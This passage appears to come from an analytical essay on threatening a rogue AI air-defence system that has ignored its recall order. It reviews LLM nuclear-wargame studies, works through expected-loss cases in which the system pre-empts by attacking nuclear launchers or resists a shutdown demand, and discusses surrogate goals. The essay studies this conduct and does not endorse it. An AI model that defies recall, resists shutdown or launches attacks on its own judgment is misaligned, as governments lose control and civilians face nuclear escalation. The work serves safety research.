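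Testing each sentence alone could settle this. If DeepSeek's rate rose by 8 points with only the survival sentence and stayed flat with only the nuclear sentence, the danger to the nation would be responsible for the rise. If the results were reversed, the suggestion in the nuclear sentence would be responsible.

Even then, it would not test a hostage threat, because the survival sentence says that the country is in danger but not that the danger will pass if the model holds back. In some scenarios the sentence is not about people. One version refers to a threat to "national interests."

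### A defenceless enemy

A third study from 2026, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, looked at whether models take the other side's people into account. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a ten-round contest. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch meant certain victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

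Five models launched in most runs whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective. When its side was already winning comfortably, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When its side was losing and could win only by launching, it launched in 97 percent of English runs and 90 percent of Japanese ones. It rarely held back once the gain was large enough, as the basic condition would predict.

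In Japanese, Claude often brought up the human cost unprompted, writing in one case that nothing could justify sacrificing millions of lives when victory was already certain. In English runs from the same winning position, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent notes that this does not show that moral reasoning caused Claude to hold back, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

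The model would have done the killing itself, so a rule against killing and concern for the victims again explain its restraint equally well. The victims were also foreigners. For both reasons, the study provides little evidence about a system built to protect its own country's people, except that such a system's apparent concern for life might change with the language it reasons in.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied widely across the three studies. As an adviser in the benchmark, it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 1 in 10,000 crisis responses. In Payne's games with deadlines, it escalated to 450 or above every time. Against Touchent's defenceless opponent, it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version. The benchmark had no score, while the model's goal in both games was to win. If a military model were equally sensitive to its goal, its response to a threat would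 depend heavily on how its developers had defined success.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of threatening people the model values. An experiment could do so by varying who is threatened, whether holding fire would keep them safe, and whose weapon would kill them.

In one possible test, a language model runs a simulated air-defence battery and must decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. Its instructions name the country whose people it protects. Firing would save an unmanned radar station but no lives, so that the weight the model gives to lives does not cancel out of the basic condition. The game should give no points for using force and deduct none for holding fire, so that the model does not lose simply by complying.

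The rival then announces that it will strike a city if the battery fires. In a second version, the rival is equally likely to strike whether or not the battery fires. A model that holds fire in the first version but fires in the second is responding to the threat. A model that holds fire in both may just become cautious whenever a prompt mentions deaths.

Two more versions distinguish concern for the people in the city from a constraint against harming them directly. In both, the danger is debris falling on the city when the battery's own interceptor hits the aircraft. In the first, holding fire spares the city. In the second, a neighbouring battery will shoot the aircraft down over the same district if this one doesn't, so the people face the same risk either way. Concern for them then gives the model no reason to hold fire, but the constraint still does, because the other battery would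 cause the debris.

If the threat is large enough to outweigh the radar station, the predictions are:

| Danger to the city | Concern | Constraint only | Attached to intercepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival strikes only if the battery fires | Holds fire | Fires | Fires |
| Rival is equally likely to strike either way | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Battery's own debris, and holding fire spares the city | Holds fire | Holds fire | Fires |
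| Battery's own debris, or a neighbour's if it holds fire | Fires | Holds fire | Fires |

The researchers would run all four versions with the rival threatening, in turn, a city in the home country, a city of the same size abroad and an evacuated town at home. If the model held fire equally often for both cities, it would be protecting people in general, and the rival would have no special reason to threaten the home population. If it held fire for the evacuated town, it would be protecting territory.

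That makes twelve versions. Distinguishing a model that fires in 50 percent of runs from one that fires in 60 percent takes about 390 runs per version, or roughly 4,700 in total. Jensen and colleagues collected about eighty times as many responses. The runs should cover many scenarios, because repeated answers to the same one tend to be similar.

The researchers should also check that the model understands the threat. They could give the same prompt to separate copies, so that the question doesn't influence the decision, and ask how likely the strike is if the battery fires and if it doesn't. If the two estimates were the same, a failed threat would show only that the model had missed the link between firing and the strike or thought the rival was bluffing.

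A useful experiment would test both a model given only a written instruction to protect the home country and a model fine-tuned to favour its people. The instruction may produce only convincing role-play, and Zhou and Ackerman's competition entries suggest that a trained preference may not affect behaviour.

No version of this experiment could put real people at risk, and a model may treat an invented city as part of a game. The researchers could make the stakes a little more real by setting aside a donation to a hospital in the home country, telling the model they will cancel the donation if the battery fires, and keeping their word.

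## A worked scenario: an air-defence system that ignores its recall

Until someone runs such an experiment, the nearest substitute is a hypothetical worked example with made-up numbers. This one takes the air-defence case and adds the system's ability to strike first, which the basic condition left out.

### Four parties and a city

As before, the system has ignored its recall order and keeps shooting at the rival's aircraft near the border. The rival has a small nuclear force on a few mobile launchers. During a lull, the rival announces that it will destroy a port city of a million people if the system fires again.

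The system gives each resident's life full weight, but it values getting rid of the aircraft as much as saving 20,000 lives. Assume that it has received and understood the ultimatum, though a real system might do neither. Besides its interceptors, it controls some longer-range missiles that can reach the rival's launchers.

The rival wants to fly safely and can only guess how much the system values the city. It could keep its aircraft away from the border, giving up the airspace but losing no lives, or it could attack the system's batteries. It is most likely to threaten the city if it cannot find the batteries and will not give up the airspace.

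The home government wants the shooting to stop and the city to survive. It cannot make the system obey, but it knows more about the system than anyone else does, and it can evacuate people, pass information to the rival or threaten to retaliate.

The residents may learn of the threat from the news. They cannot plead with the system and can only leave. They might not want the rival to destroy the system, because it also protects them from the rival's missiles.

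### Three choices instead of two

The basic condition compares acting with refraining. A system that can reach the rival's launchers also has the option of pre-emption. Let f be the chance that its attack fails to destroy them all, in which case the rival is certain to retaliate against the city. The expected costs, measured in lives at full weight, are

comply: w × L × p0

defy: w × L × p1 − g

pre-empt: w × L × f − g

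The gain g reduces the expected loss from both defying and pre-empting, because either way the system goes on shooting at aircraft. With a million residents at full weight, w × L is 1,000,000. Suppose the system estimates a 0.30 chance of a strike if it fires, a 0.05 chance if it does not, and a 0.90 chance that its own attack would succeed. Its expected loss is then 50,000 if it complies, 300,000 − 20,000 = 280,000 if it defies, and 100,000 − 20,000 = 80,000 if it pre-empts. The threat works in this case because complying has the lowest expected loss, so the system complies.

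Now suppose the system learns that some of the rival's generals want to destroy the port whatever happens, so it raises p0 to 0.15. The expected loss from complying rises to 150,000, while the other two figures stay the same. Pre-emption now has the lowest expected loss, so the system attacks the rival's nuclear launchers, even though the rival has not changed its threat.

### How concern for a city can lead to an attack

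The system attacks the launchers because it cares about the city. Suppose the attack also uses up missiles that the system values at 10,000 lives. With p0 at 0.15, a system that gives the residents full weight still attacks, because it counts the loss from attacking as 90,000 lives and the loss from complying as 150,000. A system that gives each resident a hundredth of full weight keeps shooting at aircraft but leaves the launchers alone, because it values the missiles more than saving the city. The rival then loses only some aircraft, whereas an attack on the launchers may start a nuclear war.

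Extra concern does not solve the problem. Complying beats pre-empting only if

p0 < f − g / (w × L)

which works out at 0.08 with the original figures, ignoring the cost of missiles. Raising w pushes that limit up towards f, which is 0.10, but never past it. If the system thinks that the rival has more than a 10 percent chance of striking a city that complied, no amount of concern will make it comply.

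The formula does not contain p1, the chance of a strike if the system fires at aircraft. If the rival convinced the system that this chance was 0.60 instead of 0.30, the expected loss from defying would rise to 580,000, but the expected losses from complying and pre-empting would not change. In the basic condition, lowering p0 by a point helps the rival as much as raising p1 by a point, but once pre-empting is the main alternative to complying, only lowering p0 helps.

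Worse, the usual ways of raising p1 tend to raise p0 as well. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the political scientist Reid Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. A rival that fuels its missiles to look serious may become more willing to launch them, because it fears the system might destroy them on the ground. Goldstein describes a similar trap in which either side may attack first because it expects the other to.

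The rival has better options than a more emphatic threat. It could hide its launchers well enough that an attack on them had only an even chance of success. Pre-emption would then lead to 480,000 expected deaths, and the system would comply even with p0 at 0.15. Hiding the launchers would also give the rival less reason to strike early. Alternatively, it could threaten a heavier punishment for an attack on its launchers than for firing at aircraft. If a failed attack would lead to more than 1.7 million deaths instead of one million, complying would again result in fewer expected deaths than pre-emption.

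These figures assume that the system gives no weight to the rival's people. If it gave them full weight and expected its attack to kill more than 70,000 of them, it would comply.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) raises a related worry that an AI with broadly human-level abilities, if put in charge of cyber defence, might take the job to include attacking any computer system it judged potentially hostile. That is speculation about a different kind of weapon, and it assumes the AI would misread its mandate. The system in this scenario has read its mandate correctly and attacks to protect the city.

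### Better defences

The Cold War worry that defending cities makes an attack more likely applies here too. Suppose the system's interceptors prevent either 80 percent of the harm, leaving 200,000 lives at risk, or 95 percent, leaving 50,000. The table ignores the cost of the missiles used in an attack, and its negative figures are net gains.

| Case | Comply | Defy | Pre-empt | Cheapest choice |
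|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50,000 | 280,000 | 80,000 | Comply |
| Weaker assurance (p0 = 0.15) | 150,000 | 280,000 | 80,000 | Pre-empt |
| Defences prevent 80% of the harm | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0 | Pre-empt |
| Defences prevent 95% of the harm | 2,500 | −5,000 | −15,000 | Pre-empt |

Defences make attack more attractive because fewer people would die if it failed. With these numbers, pre-emption becomes preferable to compliance once the defences prevent 60 percent of the harm, while plain defiance becomes preferable to compliance only at 92 percent. A system without long-range missiles would therefore comply at 80 percent and keep firing at 95 percent.

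Attacking has only a small advantage in the two defended cases. If the attack used up missiles worth more than 10,000 lives, the system would instead comply at 80 percent and defy the threat without attacking at 95 percent. The rival could also aim more missiles at the city to make up for those it expects to lose, but this would make it look more dangerous.

Evacuation has the same effect on the figures as interception. If the home government moved 95 percent of the residents out, 50,000 people would remain and the threat would stop working. Any responsible government would evacuate them even though the threat might be the only thing restraining the system.

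### A system that values land

The threat would fail against a system that cared about territory instead of people. If the system valued the ground under the city as much as 30,000 lives and the residents not at all, complying would mean a loss of 1,500 on that scale, while defying would bring a net gain of 11,000. If the rival then carried out the threat, a million people would die because the rival had misjudged what the system valued.

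Suppose the rival instead threatened to seize a border province, and the system valued that province as highly as the first system valued the city. The figures for complying and defying would be the same as in the original case. Pre-emption would be harder, because an invading army is harder to destroy than a few launchers. But the rival may want the province for itself, which would weaken its assurance.

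For the residents, this is the better threat, because they could leave the province without weakening it.

### When one demand leads to another

Suppose the first threat works and the system stops firing. The rival then moves from deterrence to compellence by demanding that the system pull its batteries back 100 kilometres and, later, switch off its radars.

Compellence usually fails. *When Do Threats Work?* found that even coercers stronger than their targets achieved their aims only 36 percent of the time. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists several reasons. Leaders do not want to be seen giving in, people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and each concession can leave the target weaker against the next demand. Embarrassment may not matter to an air-defence system, and the system may or may not have picked up the human attachment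 to the status quo. But a concession can leave it weaker against the next demand, just as it can a human target.

The system also has to consider what complying would reveal to the rival. Pauly argues that targets fear conceding partly because a concession can give the coercer new information and invite further threats. The rival can only guess whether the system values the city until the system stops firing, which would be good evidence that threatening the city works.

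Expecting more demands can be enough to make the system attack. Suppose it foresees three demands, values refusing each one at 20,000 lives, and believes that destroying the launchers would end all three. Pre-emption now gains it 60,000 instead of 20,000, so its net loss from attacking falls from 80,000 to 40,000. The loss from complying is still at least 50,000, so the system attacks, even though it thinks the rival is unlikely to strike if it complies.

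Pauly's evidence comes from attempts to stop four countries from getting nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programme and let inspectors in, but did not fully confess. Its leaders gradually decided that nothing they did would get sanctions lifted. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and chose defiance.

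Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Pauly finds that the invasion of Iraq mainly made Muammar Qaddafi demand more assurance, although the usual explanation is that it frightened him into the decision. American and British officials showed him intelligence from inside the black market that supplied him, so he knew that confessing would tell them little new. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him. A system that had read about Qaddafi would have reason to doubt any rival's promise.

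Four cases about nuclear programmes cannot prove a general rule, and one episode is a partial exception. In 2003 Iran scaled back its weapons work under military threat, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly points out that the concession was only partial and Iran moved some of the work underground. The threat of invasion was also unusually severe, and targets will accept a less reliable promise to avoid a worse punishment.

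His remedies apply reasonably well to the air-defence case. One is to tie each punishment to a single demand, so that meeting the demand brings some relief. Another is to show control over anyone else who might carry out the punishment, such as the generals who want to destroy the port. A third is to show the target that the coercer already knows what a concession would reveal. If the home government had given the rival its test results, the system would reveal less by complying, but the rival would also know exactly what to threaten.

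A natural stopping point would help too. Goldstein borrows Schelling's observation that wars tend to stay limited at conspicuous lines such as rivers, coasts and borders, because each side expects the other to notice them. "Do not fire across the border" has an obvious limit that "move back 100 kilometres" lacks, because the next demand could just as easily be 150. Goldstein also revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published "price lists" that would match each act of war to a fixed penalty. Such a list might suit a machine well, provided the machine believed the rival would stick to it.

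No reassurance is likely to persuade the system to meet the last demand, that it shut itself down. Goldstein argues that bargains over an off-switch are unusually hard to strike, because the side that accepts the switch can no longer resist whatever comes next. A system that cared about the city would also object that switching off would leave the residents with no protection from the rival's missiles. Pauly warns in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that compellence can undermine deterrence. By pressing for a shutdown, the rival could lose the ceasefire it won with its first threat.

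### Whether the rival would carry it out

If the system fires again, the rival has to decide whether to kill a million people whose own government wanted the firing to stop. As at Newbury, carrying out the threat would gain nothing. It might also bring nuclear retaliation, because the home government could still control its nuclear weapons after losing control of its air defences. Schwartz and Horowitz's article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) gives retaliation as one of two reasons nuclear threats usually lack credibility. The other is the nuclear taboo, which would surely be stronger against striking a country whose government had asked for the shooting to stop.

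The system may expect the rival to back down for these reasons. With p0 at 0.05, the threat stops working once p1 falls below 0.07.

The home government could help or hurt by promising to retaliate. If the promise halved both of the system's estimates, the expected loss would be 25,000 from complying, 80,000 from pre-empting and 130,000 from defying. Compliance would win more comfortably than before, because the system would be less afraid of a strike without cause. But suppose the promise cut p1 to 0.06 and left p0 at 0.05, perhaps because the remaining danger was an accident that no promise could prevent. The expected loss would then be 40,000 from defying and 50,000 from complying, and the system would go on firing because the government, in trying to protect its city, had removed the one threat restraining its own weapon.

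### Letting a machine carry out the threat

A rival that expects the system to treat its threat as a bluff could let a computer decide whether to carry it out. The Soviet Union partly did this with Dead Hand, a system that looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. A fully automatic version would launch without anyone having to make the decision at the time.

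Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find such threats more convincing. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and half read that a computer would.

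Participants thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat when the computer was in charge than when Putin was. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line, at 20 percent compared with 10.9 percent. In a second experiment on about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz left out the sentence saying who would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but Schwartz and Horowitz could no longer be confident that it made people more willing to back down.

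They also surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament and got a different result. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, yet their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. In their article, they write that automation made threats "more credible" but don't mention that this was true only of the public.

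Survey participants estimated the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO crossed the line, which is p1 in the basic condition, and the chance of an accidental attack if it did not, which is close to p0. In the first experiment, automation raised the accident estimate by about 13 points, slightly more than it raised the estimate for crossing the line. If the air-defence system reacted as those participants did, p1 would rise to 0.42 and p0 to 0.18. The expected loss would then be 180,000 from complying and still only 80,000 from pre-empting, so the rival would have provoked an attack on its launchers by automating its threat.

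But the participants became more willing to back down even though the gap between the two estimates had hardly changed. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the MPs' figures for accidents as 26 percent with Putin in charge and 28 percent with a computer. On average, the MPs thought that respecting the line would lower the risk of nuclear use by only 11 or 12 points, and automation did not widen that gap either. Perhaps danger makes people cautious even when caution barely reduces it. Software that had learned from human writing might share that habit, but software that compared expected costs would not. The participants also could not choose to destroy the launchers first, and because the survey tested how people respond to an automated threat, it cannot show how a machine would respond.

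If the rival automates, it also risks building a second military system that ignores a recall, and this one would have nuclear weapons.

### A government with reason to help its enemy

The home government would much rather the rival destroy the batteries than the city. Generous and colleagues ask how escalatory an attack on an adversary's AI infrastructure would be. Such an attack would normally carry a worrying risk of escalation, but here the home government could invite it and supply maps. It could also tell the rival which radar frequencies the system uses, or send its own engineers to cut the power.

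Doing so would be dangerous because the system may be the country's only protection against the same rival, and whatever the government reveals about it could help that rival in a later war. The government's attempts to disable the system could also undermine the rival's assurance. If the system held its fire and then found engineers cutting its power, it might conclude that complying had only made it easier to attack.

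The rival has to decide whether to believe that the government has lost control. A state that wanted to shoot down its neighbour's aircraft without taking the blame could order the attacks and claim that its software had stopped responding to commands. Generous and colleagues warn that AI may weaken deterrence by making attacks hard to trace, giving cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons as examples. In the air-defence case, everyone can see where the missiles come from, but the rival can't be sure whether anyone ordered the launches.

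Pretending would also give a government a bargaining advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automation to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that the other driver has to swerve. A government that falsely claimed to have lost control would appear equally unable to back down, though it still could.

The rival could test the government's claim to have lost control by asking for the locations of the batteries. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the government is pretending at 30 percent. It expects a government that has lost control to share the locations 60 percent of the time, and one that is pretending to share them 10 percent of the time. If the government shares them, the chance that it is pretending falls to about 7 percent. If it refuses, the chance rises only to 49 percent, because a government that has lost control also has good reasons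 to keep its defences secret. After a refusal, the rival would therefore see a roughly even chance that the government it is threatening is able to comply.

That doubt makes a rival more likely to threaten the city. If the government is only pretending to have lost control, the threat is ordinary deterrence and might well succeed. A rival that cannot tell whether the government is pretending may therefore make the threat, hoping that somebody on the other side can call off the firing. The residents of a state that has truly lost control would be in danger partly because other states might falsely claim to have lost it.

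### How new this kind of hostage would be

Rulers have long threatened hostages to influence someone else, so the question is whether the AI's relationship to the people it was built to protect is any different.

| Case | Who must give way | Do they govern the hostages? | Can the hostages influence them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newbury, 1152 | John Marshal, the boy's father | Only as a parent | Hardly, since the boy was about five |
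| Cold War cities | The two governments | Yes | Somewhat, more in a democracy |
| Serbia, 1941 | Guerrilla commanders | No, except in areas they held | Yes, through food, shelter and recruits |
| A dictator's subjects | The dictator | Yes | By revolt, desertion or flight |
| The port city | The air-defence system | No | No |

Taken separately, most features of this scenario have precedents. When kidnappers demand a ransom, the family decides whether to pay, and the government is a bystander that wants the hostage back. Armed groups have often fired across borders from countries whose governments could not stop them, and neighbours have responded by threatening the whole country. The exiled Yugoslav government could not call off the guerrillas in Serbia, although it was on their side and did not want to help Germany disable them.

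A sceptic could go further and say that the subjects of dictators have always been in this position, so it may make little difference to people under threat whether a tyrant or a machine decides. Ordinary Iraqis suffered under sanctions in the 1990s because of decisions they had no part in. They could not vote Saddam out, and their hardship affected his choices only as far as he cared about it or feared its consequences.

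The sceptic is largely right about the residents' position, but the strategic position is different. Saddam, like the Soviet leaders, needed his people. They pumped his oil and served in his army, and in 1991 many of them rose against him. The air-defence system needs nothing from the city, so a threat to the residents can influence it only through its concern for them. And even if the residents and their government both wanted to surrender, they could not make the system stop firing.

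## A design proposal: giving threats a harmless target

While building the air-defence system, the home state could train it to care about an empty building in the desert slightly more than it cares about the port city. A rival would then do better to threaten the building, and if the rival carried out the threat, nobody would die. The building's survival would be a *surrogate goal*, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what people care about. Researchers developed the idea for AI agents in general, and weapons raise some problems that are mostly absent from their examples.

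### From a platinum sphere to a theory

Caspar Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He was then working at the Center, a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) named the idea and illustrated it with a deliberately silly example. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes herself so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and he makes it, she loses nothing she originally cared about.

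People can't easily change what they want, so Baumann thought the trick was more realistic for AI systems than for humans. But he wondered whether the fury people feel when someone burns their flag is a natural version of it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) turned the idea into a formal theory in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would have bargained. In the paper, people have representatives they trust play a game for them, and may agree beforehand to change the representatives' instructions. They can agree to a safe Pareto improvement without estimating how likely the representatives are to fight or give in.

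*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and if both dare, they crash. The players sign a binding agreement to write their choices on paper and accept the scores in the right-hand column, which lists the first player's score first.

| Choices | Original scores | Scores under the agreement |
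|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new score is half the old one plus 2.5. Since this keeps each player's options in the same order and the gaps between them in the same proportion, both players should choose as they would have before. When both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve. The other improvements come from the second player conceding outright, which they would never normally do. This is worth 8 to the first player, who then passes some of it back.

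This deal doesn't require the two players to agree about who would have backed down. A simpler deal, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, is worth 3 to each player. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to score 5 by daring, so both reject the coin toss.

Surrogate goals apply the same reasoning to threats. The two sides bargain as hard as before, but the worst outcome is less bad. The Center also describes a version in which the sides keep their original demands but settle a deadlock by accepting the result of a simulated war.

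### The city and the empty building

Suppose the system values the city at 100 and the building at 101. As in the first air-defence example, firing adds 0.25 to the chance that the rival carries out its threat. A threat against the city therefore adds an expected loss of 25, which deters the system from firing if it values firing at less than 25. A threat against the building adds an expected loss of 25.25. This gives the rival slightly more leverage, enough to make it prefer threatening the building if the two threats are otherwise equal.

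The system has to give way to threats against the building about as readily as it did to threats against the city. If it valued the building at only 50, the rival would gain more by threatening the city and would go back to that. If it valued the building at 200, the rival could demand twice as much. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy that meets this requirement *concession-equivalent*.

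The system is therefore still open to extortion. The rival can make it stop firing and then return with further demands. Baumann says a surrogate goal does not prevent this. It helps when bargaining fails. If the system defied ten ultimatums and the rival carried out three of them, three buildings would be ruined, whereas three million people might have died without the surrogate goal.

The figure of 101 is right only if both threats are equally believable, and they probably aren't. A rival might well hesitate to destroy a city, but it would lose little more than a missile by destroying an empty building. If firing raised the chance of a strike on the building by 0.75, a building valued at 101 would give the rival three times the leverage it had before. The designers would have to set the value at about 34 to keep the rival's leverage roughly the same.

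They would also have to do this without knowing the rival's costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) treats the threat as a bargaining problem. Let T be what the target loses if the threatener carries out the threat, C what carrying it out costs the threatener, and α how credible the threat is. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal, the target hands over

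α × (T − C) / 2

With T = 100, C = 20 and α = 0.5, the target gives up 20. If the surrogate is easier to attack, so that C is 10, the target gives up 22.5. Baumann regards the designers' guess as a trade-off between leaving the city as the better target, if they guess too low, and making the system easier to extort, if they guess too high.

### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory, and in the harmless version it threatens to burn its own money instead.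 If the surrogate goal works, a model gives in to the harmless threat exactly as often as it gave in to the ordinary one before it was given the goal.

Explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step method. The model first checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites the surrogate as an ordinary threat, then answers the rewritten version in a new conversation that never mentions burning money. The researchers separated the steps because the model might be less likely to give in if the conversation showed that no real harm would follow.

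The researchers also tested the models on 1,216 situations in which someone might burn money but nobody was making a threat. Fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour by about 9 percent and the three-step method by roughly 1 to 5 percent, so the researchers preferred the three-step method overall.

The experiment used old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It suggests that designers can make a model treat the two threats alike, but it can't show that a rival would switch targets, because it had no threatener choosing what to threaten.

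### Why a rival might still threaten the city

The rival has to believe that the system values the building. Outsiders learn what someone values mainly by watching what they do, and Baumann describes the
problem this creates in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. If the system never spends anything on the building, it appears not to care about it, but spending heavily wastes resources. Baumann hopes that designers of advanced AI can make its goals visible to everyone. For an air-defence system, that would mean letting a potential enemy inspect the software that decides when to fire.

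The home state would also be tempted to cheat by using a fake surrogate, which would attract threats that the system could safely ignore. A rival that suspected this would go back to threatening the city. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers promises that the other side can verify without an inspection, by watching what happens afterwards, such as a promise not to take certain actions. A rival could promise in this way never to attack cities, but the check would come too late for the people in the first city it attacked.

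Another difficulty is that the building does nothing to remove existing missiles that can reach the port. This doesn't seem to matter for threats aimed at the system, because the same missiles can reach the desert and the rival only has to find the building a better target. But the home government won't give up anything important to save an empty building, so rivals will go on threatening cities to influence governments.

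This matters most when the rival suspects that the home government is only pretending to have lost control. A threat against the building would influence only the system, so an uncertain rival would probably threaten the city to put pressure on the government as well.

A surrogate also can't help if the rival wants to destroy the port for its own reasons. The rival might also threaten both targets at once, which puts 201 at stake instead of 101. To address that problem, Baumann proposes a surrogate that can grow, such as a sphere that is worse the bigger it gets. The designers could have the system value a row of empty buildings, so that a rival wanting a larger threat could add another building to it rather than the city. That works only if adding a building is easier than adding a city, and for a state with nuclear missiles the difference may be small.

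### What the building would do to the system

A surrogate goal could also distort the system's ordinary work. Suppose one missile is heading for the city and another for the building, and the system has one interceptor left. If it values the building at 101 and the city at 100, it saves the building.

Baumann suggests a dormant goal, which would make the system care about the building only when someone attacks it to carry out a threat. That would help with accidents and ordinary bombing, but the system would still abandon the city if the rival was carrying out a threat against the building at the same time. The Center's concession-equivalent policy is a better solution because it leaves the system's preferences alone and changes only how it responds to demands. Such a system would agree to stop firing at aircraft if that would save the building, but it would never use an interceptor to defend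 the building.

The system can also respond to a threat by attacking the rival's launchers, which was sometimes its best option in the worked scenario. If it treated the building like the city, it might start a nuclear war, with real deaths, to protect an empty building. If the designers ruled out attacking to protect the building, the rival could threaten it more safely than the city and would have more leverage than before. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that when the threatened party can take countermeasures, it is unclear what the matching response to a surrogate threat would be.

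If failed bargaining does less harm, everyone may also bargain harder. A government that expects threats to fall on an empty building has less reason to restrain its system. The Center expects others to accept such arrangements only if taking part doesn't lead to bigger demands. A possible safeguard is to install the surrogate first and let the agent that has it decide how hard to bargain, since that agent has something to lose.

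Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, independently considered a similar decoy and rejected it. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he worried about outcomes worse than death. An AI with a complete description of what humans value would also have a description of what they most dread. A single error that reversed the sign of its goals could make it pursue what humans dread, and an extortionist could use the same description to choose the most effective threat. With the decoy, the AI would instead treat the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it as the worst possible event. Both the error and the extortion would then produce only pieces of paper.

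Yudkowsky thought this would fail because the AI would notice that nobody would make the paper if the AI didn't mind. That would give it a reason to leave the rule out of any successor it built. Baumann accepts that this incentive exists, but replies that the AI could commit to keeping the rule, or value keeping it for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's objection is more serious for a drifted system than for Baumann's Alice. The surrogate matters only if the system has stopped obeying, which means some of its intended goals have already changed or disappeared. A strange attachment to a building in the desert, which never comes up in daily operations, does not seem like the goal most likely to survive. If the system lost it but still cared about the city, the rival might keep threatening the building, find that this achieved nothing, and threaten the city instead.

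### Keeping the option open

In April 2026 the Center published a research agenda on how to stop people and AI systems from ruling out safe Pareto improvements by mistake. The Center thinks advanced AIs would probably discover these arrangements themselves, but that hasty commitments could rule them out first. For example, if two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource before either can see what the other has done, they are committed to a conflict that neither wanted.

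Sensible-looking safety rules could do similar damage. The Center gives the example of a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal even when doing so would help. Armed forces would presumably want a rule like this for their weapons, and with good reason. They could avoid this problem by installing the surrogate goal before the rule took effect. The rule would then help preserve it.

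The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments, overlook a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly available, or make plain mistakes in reasoning about one. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported that it had posted only a brief account of its first tests and that a lack of staff was holding the work back. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is closer to a plan than a set of findings. It describes a workflow, next steps and a rough idea of what should count as a failure. The Center's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with plenty of background material. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

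### Refusing every threat

A home state could instead build a system that never gives in to threats. If rivals believed this, they would have nothing to gain by threatening the city, and the system could still care about the people there.

The figures from the worked scenario show how reliable this policy would have to be. If the system complies with the ultimatum, it loses 70,000, made up of 50,000 expected deaths from a strike that may come anyway and the 20,000 it gives up by letting the aircraft pass. If it defies the ultimatum, the expected deaths are 300,000. Assuming the rival never strikes without first making a threat, a policy of refusing loses less than complying if the rival still makes a threat on fewer than about 23 percent of the occasions when it could, since 70,000 is about 23 percent of 300,000.

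Some rivals will make the threat anyway. They may not believe the policy is real, or may have committed themselves before they heard of it. Baumann adds that threateners might punish those who adopt such policies to discourage others, and the punishment would fall on the city. He suggests introducing a surrogate goal before trying any such policy, so that the punishment can also be directed at that goal instead.

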